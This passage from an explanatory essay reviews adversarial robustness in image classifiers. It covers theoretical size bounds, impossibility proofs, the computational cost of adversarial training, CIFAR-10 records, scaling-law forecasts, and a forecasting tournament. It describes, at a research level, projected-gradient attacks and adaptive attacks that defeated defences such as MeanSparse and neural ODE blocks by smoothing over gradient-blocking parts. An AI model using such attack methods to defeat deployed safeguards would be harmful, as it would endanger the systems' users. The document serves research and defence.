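Models built since then have reached some of these sizes. DINOv3, with 6.7 billion parameters, exceeds the 2.6 billion in the table, and ViT-22B, with 22 billion, falls within Bubeck and Sellke's own range. But both were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, and the required size grows with the number of training images. ViT-22B's 4 billion training images would require 160 billion parameters even at an effective dimension of 40. However, the theorem applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early could avoid the requirement. So it is unclear whether today's largest encoders are big enough by this measure, or whether the measure applies to them.

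Sufficient size would not guarantee robustness. The theorem rules out smooth solutions for small models, but it doesn't imply that training a large model will find one. AlexNet has 60 million parameters, more than the lowest figure in the table, yet attacks fooled it easily. Later versions of the theorem, such as *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), cover more kinds of data and model, but they also give only a minimum size.

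Adversarial training makes the extra parameters useful. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments on MNIST in which robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. Their rule gives 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST, which is right to within about a factor of ten.

### Proofs that no classifier can be robust

The strongest pessimistic results come from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If a region fills half of such a space, almost every point outside it lies only a short distance from it. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applies this to classifiers. If a classifier assigns a class to no more than half of all possible pictures, the other pictures fill at least half the space, so nearly every picture of that class should be close to one that the classifier labels differently.

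For brightness values between 0 and 1, and changes whose squares sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$, they prove that a random picture from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon} .$$

Here $U$ measures how tightly the class is concentrated. It is 1 if the pictures are spread evenly over all possible combinations of brightness values, and grows as they are concentrated in a smaller part of that space. The formula doesn't include the classifier's size, design or training data, so if $U$ is small enough, scaling can't fix the brittleness.

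At $\varepsilon = 10$, which for an ImageNet-sized picture is a typical change of 6 or 7 steps per value, the guarantee holds unless $U$ exceeds about $10^{274}$. Even slight concentration can exceed that limit, because it multiplies across 150,528 values. If a class used 99% of the range of each value, $U$ would be $10^{657}$ and the theorem would guarantee nothing at this $\varepsilon$. If it used a tenth of each range, the theorem would guarantee adversarial examples only for $\varepsilon$ above about 235, while the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples.

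Natural photographs are highly concentrated in the space of possible images, since almost every combination of brightness values looks like static. Schmidt and colleagues objected to a similar impossibility proof because it applied equally to people, who recognise the altered pictures easily. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated. If people are robust classifiers of photographs, this also implies that photographs are concentrated, and impossibility proofs that assume otherwise don't apply to photographs.

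People are not perfectly robust, though. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used adversarially trained networks to compute perturbations with $\varepsilon$ up to 30. These perturbations changed what people saw in the pictures, while random ones of the same size did not. Human vision is therefore evidence that robustness is possible against smaller perturbations, but not against perturbations of every size.

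Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the limit on robustness depends on the data and on the size of the permitted change. They also show that high dimensionality doesn't itself make classifiers easier to fool. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels adds dimensions, but the best possible classifier is no easier to fool if the permitted change grows in proportion. Yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits with about as many dimensions, even after adversarial training. The limit on robustness may therefore be lower for complex images than for simple ones, and nobody knows what it is for photographs.

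*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) suggests that such limits could result from very small error rates. Its test problem was to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts that a network trained on a million points made no errors on 10 million random ones, yet adversarial examples existed on the spheres. *Adversarial Spheres* concludes that even if impossibility results held for other datasets, defence would still be possible but would require better generalisation. The improvement needed could be too small for any ordinary test set to detect.

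### Impossible or expensive

In a 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether scaling would fix the brittleness of vision models. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep odd errors that a clever search could find, and wrote, "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power". Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

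The linear account and non-robust features support Yudkowsky only if "more computing power" means more of the same training. Under both, a different training objective might still work, which is what Christiano had in mind. The results of Schmidt and colleagues and of Bubeck and Sellke closely fit Christiano's guess, since they concern what robustness requires and give no reason to think it unattainable. The conflict described by Tsipras and colleagues suggests that robustness may also reduce accuracy. Only the inevitability proofs would rule out success for every method, and they depend on an assumption about natural images. Human vision gives good reason to doubt that assumption, at least for changes people hardly notice.

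Robustness could still require more parameters or data than is practical. The theory doesn't settle this, because the figures in the parameter table differ by a factor of 40,000 depending on how one counts images and dimensions, and the data requirement has unknown constants. Finding out requires training robust networks of increasing size and measuring how fast they improve.

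## Adversarial training: scaling laws and the forecasts made of it

Since 2017, researchers have trained hundreds of networks to resist adversarial attacks, most of them on CIFAR-10, and the results are regular enough to fit curves to. Robust accuracy on that dataset has risen from 44% to almost 74%. The curves suggest that reaching human-level robust accuracy by scale alone would take about a billion times as much computation as the current record-holder used.

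### A minimum over weights of a maximum over changes

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to make the loss $L$ small on the training pictures. Adversarial training tries to make it small on the worst permitted version of each picture:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures $x$ with labels $y$. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training on adversarial examples in 2014, and Madry and colleagues made this min-max form standard in 2017.

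In an invented example, one setting of a network's parameters gives a loss of 0.1 on a picture of a kettle and 5.0 on the most damaging version of that picture. Another setting gives 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training leads to the first setting because its loss on the original picture is lower. Adversarial training leads to the second because its loss on the damaging version is lower. The second network is slightly worse on ordinary kettles but much harder to fool.

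The training program approximates the inner maximum by attacking the network it is training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical recipe for CIFAR-10. For each picture, the program starts from a random change and takes ten steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2/255, keeping the total change within 8/255. It then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. The network has changed by the time the same picture comes up again, so the old alteration may no longer cause an error, and the program has to compute a new one.

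This makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. As a rough estimate, suppose that running a picture through the network takes one unit of computation, following the slopes back to the picture takes another, and working out the slopes for the parameters takes a third. An ordinary step then takes 3 units. An attack step takes 2, because it doesn't need the slopes for the parameters, so ten of them take 20. This recipe then trains on both the altered and the unaltered picture, which takes 6 more, for a total of 26 units.

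At that rate, the main training run of OpenAI's best CLIP model would have taken more than 100 days instead of 12. RobustBench lists several methods designed to speed up adversarial training, with robust accuracies of 41% to 45% on CIFAR-10. That is about what Madry and colleagues achieved, but far below the best results since.

### The record on CIFAR-10

The table shows some of the main steps on RobustBench's ranking, all at a budget of 8/255 or very close to it.

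| Published | Extra training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Madry and colleagues) | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | none | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | extra photographs | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated pictures | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million generated pictures | 93.7% | 73.7% |

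The share of images misclassified under attack fell from 56% in 2018 to 26% in 2024. But progress has slowed. Robust accuracy rose by 22.5 points between the 2018 and 2021 entries and by 7 points between the 2021 and 2024 entries, and the 2024 model still ranked first in April 2026.

Ordinary accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, which would be surprising if the two were in strong conflict. The ordinary network on the ranking has 94.8% accuracy, only a percentage point more than the 2024 model, and a robust accuracy of zero. The comparison slightly favors the robust model, because it had 300 million extra pictures and the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are close to 100%. Still, making a model robust reduces its ordinary accuracy by less than it did in 2018.

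In a 2020 paper, adding extra photographs to the CIFAR-10 training set raised the robust accuracy of a large network, WideResNet-70-16, from 57.1% to 65.9%. This agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robustness needs more data than ordinary accuracy does.

Researchers then turned to image generators, which can produce any number of training pictures. In two papers from 2021, they trained networks of three sizes on different numbers of these pictures.

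| Network | 1 million generated pictures | 100 million generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 (smallest) | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (largest) | 64.2% | 66.1% |

The largest network scored over 7 points higher than the smallest, while training on a hundred times as many images added only 2 or 3 points. The columns come from different papers, so other training details may also have changed. Image quality seems to matter more than quantity. In 2023 the same large network reached 70.7% with 50 million images from a better generator, 4.6 points more than with 100 million from an older one.

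### Defences that only looked stronger

Some defences on RobustBench scored well under the standard attacks but lower under an attack adapted to their design. A few of these defences add a component to a network that already had adversarial training, so they can be compared directly with the original network.

| Added component | Original network | With the component, standard attacks | With the component, adapted attack |
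|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block (2021) | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |

The neural ODE block, a layer based on differential equations, appeared to beat the record of its time by almost 5 points. Testers then tried the defended network on altered images computed against the original one, and accuracy dropped by 7 points. The attack that worked on MeanSparse, which simplifies a network's internal features, replaces the part that blocks gradients with a smooth approximation, so that the search can follow gradients again.

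In all three cases the defended network had lower robust accuracy than the network it was built on. The components made damaging changes harder to find without making them rarer. Other defences did much worse. Four from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.4%. Another, k-Winners-Take-All, kept 18.5% under the standard attacks and 7.4% under a longer search. An adaptive attack reduced a related model's accuracy to 0.16%.

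A jump in the record is credible only after people have tried hard to break the model. The 2024 record has held up so far, since no known attack on it is stronger than the standard one. A proof is safer evidence than a failed attack. One network on the ranking is proven robust on 32.2% of the test pictures, and the strongest attack leaves it with 32.6%, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures. But its ordinary accuracy is only 44.7%.

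### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Adversarial training takes much more computation on larger images. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, and each of the ten attack steps processes all of them. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) calls the method "notoriously resource-intensive" and notes that most studies of how to do it well have used smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10.

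The ImageNet budget of 4/255 is half the CIFAR-10 budget, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable. Among adversarially trained networks with up to about 100 million parameters, robust accuracy in 2023 ranged from roughly 30% to 55%. Larger networks generally did better, but design also mattered. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, the best general robustness came from adding a few convolutional layers at the input.

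DiffPure, an alternative to adversarial training, uses an image generator to clean up a picture before a classifier sees it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives its ImageNet accuracy as 74% on ordinary pictures and 43% under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 4/255. The best undefended model at the time reached 91% on ordinary pictures. In early 2023, robustness on ImageNet therefore still came with a large loss of ordinary accuracy, though the loss had become small on CIFAR-10.

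The best networks on CIFAR-10 are wide convolutional networks, while the best on ImageNet are transformers, possibly because transformers need more data to do well. A curve fitted to convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 may therefore be poor at predicting how large transformers trained on web photographs will perform.

### Fitting a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to its size and training data. Two teams with some members in common fitted such laws for adversarial training. Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) state their conclusion in their title, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. Bartoldson and colleagues, the second team, describe that study as smaller than theirs and say its predictions don't account for the quality of generated images.

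Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 pictures. They made the pictures at seven levels of quality, which they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones and is zero for a perfect match. It ranged from 1.65 for their best generator to 35.5 for their worst.

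For a network with $N$ parameters and $D$ training pictures of perfect quality, the law is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E .$$

The loss $L$ combines errors on attacked and unaltered pictures. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither affects $E$, so $E$ is the floor. For imperfect pictures the floor is higher:

$$E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon},$$

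where the exponent $\epsilon$ is another fitted constant and has nothing to do with the attacker's budget. The constant $B$ changes with quality in the same way.

The team also needed to know how much compute each run takes. Training these networks takes about $7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, compared with about $6ND$ for a language model. The attack steps account for part of the difference, and the rest comes from convolution, which applies each parameter at many places in the image.

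For a fixed amount of compute, the law gives the best split between model size $N$ and the number of training images $D$. With images of perfect quality, the best $N$ grows as the 0.48 power of compute and the best $D$ as the 0.52 power, so ten times the compute should go into a network about 3 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. With the worst generator, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, which means a network 5.4 times as large and fewer than twice as many images, because adding poor images stops helping sooner.

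This advice worked. The networks that held the 2023 record had about 267 million parameters, too many for their data according to this law. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters that reached 71.6%, about a point better than their comparison model. A larger run, using over $10^{21}$ operations, set the record of 73.7%. Part of the slow progress before 2024 therefore came from inefficient use of computation rather than a limit on robustness.

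### The plateau near 90%

When converted from loss to accuracy, the scaling law predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ operations. That would occupy 25,000 of the most powerful processors of 2024 for about 3,000 years, and is about a billion times the computation used to set the record.

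By the standard set out earlier, scaling can't fix brittleness if the fix takes this much compute, since nobody could afford it. The law has passed two tests: it led to a better model, and it predicted the loss on two sets of generated pictures that the team had left out of the fit. But both tests stayed close to the range of the original runs, so it is unclear how far to trust the estimate of $10^{30}$, which goes about nine powers of ten beyond the largest run.

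The plateau is less certain than the need for large amounts of compute. The team fitted three versions of the law, which can be compared by their predictions for a run of $10^{25}$ operations, about 10,000 times the record.

| Version of the law | Loss at $10^{25}$ operations, FID 1.76 | Floor, FID 1.76 | Loss at $10^{25}$ operations, perfect pictures | Floor, perfect pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
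| 1: power law through the best runs | 0.50 | not included | – | – |
| 2: the formula above | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3: also models when poor pictures stop helping | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Versions 2 and 3 agree closely. Version 1 has no floor, and for the same generated pictures it predicts a loss of 0.50, which is below the floor in the other two. All three fit the existing runs well enough for the team to use them, so the runs so far can't settle whether there is a floor. The answer depends mainly on whether the formula includes one.

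If the loss has a floor, improving image quality helps more than adding images. Under version 2, unlimited images with an FID of 1.76 would never bring the loss below 0.56, while perfect images would bring it to 0.53 with a finite amount of computation.

The law also describes only one kind of scaling. Its "unlimited data" means unlimited pictures like those in CIFAR-10, with the same ten classes, and it covers one family of convolutional networks and one training method. On unusual photographs, more of the same data did little for effective robustness, while a different mix did a lot. The scaling-law experiments don't test whether something similar holds under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest repeating the work with transformers on ImageNet, and think more efficient training methods could reduce the compute required.

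### Attacked pictures that people misread

A floor would make sense if some attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under attack. Three team members classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

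The three people correctly named about 64% of the attacked pictures, and GPT-4 named 44%. The team called a picture valid if at least two of these four got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looks like a different object, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

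If people named all of the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.5%. This is very close to the predicted plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement as support for both figures, but it is easy to read too much into it.

People misnamed some of these pictures even before the attack. Their accuracy on the originals was in the high eighties, about 25 points higher than on the attacked versions, so roughly a third of their shortfall comes from CIFAR-10 pictures being tiny and sometimes unclear. The attack was also aimed at the network, not at people. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that 90.5% therefore doesn't estimate how well people would do against changes chosen to mislead them most. The sample was also very small, with three participants who knew what the study was about.

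The exact share of attacked pictures that people misread is less certain than the fact that they misread some. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including one by Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in which such changes misled people on larger pictures and under other limits on the size of the change. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) had found that pictures altered to fool ordinary networks could also fool people, but only when they had little time to look. Extra time doesn't always help when the changes are computed against adversarially trained networks, as in the CIFAR-10 test. This is probably because these networks rely more on features people also use, so an attacker has to change something people can see.

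A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore allows some changes that people notice, and a perfect score is the wrong target. Correcting for this raises the network's score but does not bring it closer to the human score.

| | All attacked pictures | Valid pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| People, on average | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| Gap | 16.8 points | 17.0 points |

### A forecasting tournament

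Most predictions about robustness were verbal, but a few were numerical. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best results on four benchmarks as of the end of June in each of the next four years. Forecasters competed on the platform Hypermind for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. The first round ended in June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
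|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robust accuracy was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. The result, 66.6%, was slightly below the forecast but within the range the forecasters had thought reasonably likely, unlike the results for MATH and MMLU. A participant who came 70th of 146 recalls in *Personal forecasting retrospective* that he and the crowd were both far off on two of the questions.

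However, the RobustBench dates make the robustness result look worse. The model that scored 66.6% had been public since March 2021, five months before the tournament began. The forecasters expected a gain of almost 4 points, and there was none.

The record passed 70.4% in 2023, about a year later than forecast. It reached 73.7% in 2024 and stayed there through June 2025, the last date in the tournament. If the record had risen each year by as much as the crowd expected for the first, it would have reached about 82%. It actually rose 7 points over the four years, less than half as much.

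One benchmark is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but the same forecasters were at the same time too pessimistic about mathematics, exams and video, and too optimistic about resistance to attack. People who extrapolated from general progress in AI to adversarial robustness would also have been too optimistic about robustness.

### Whether anyone will solve robustness in time

The FAR.AI essay of March 2023 gave probabilities for the broader question of whether researchers will solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society as the industrial revolution did.

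| Adversarial robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* counts the problem as "solved" if nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This definition would still be met if attackers could always trick an AI system into giving them 10% more in a trade. An image classifier with 75% robust accuracy might therefore be good enough in a system with other safeguards, while one with 99% might not be if its remaining errors were dangerous. The probabilities cover language models and game-playing programs as well as vision, so they can't be converted into a forecast for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

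The 20% is based on the hope of either a sudden insight into how to train robust systems or steady improvement as systems become more capable. The essay says such an insight is hard to predict and so can't be ruled out. It adds that a solution within ten years seemed unlikely after the limited progress of the previous ten, so people who expect transformative AI soon should put the probability lower.

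It is too early to tell how accurate these numbers are. The CIFAR-10 record rose 3 points between 2023 and 2024 through higher-quality generated images, more computation and a better balance between the two. This progress was gradual, and the ranking showed no sign of a sudden jump by April 2026.
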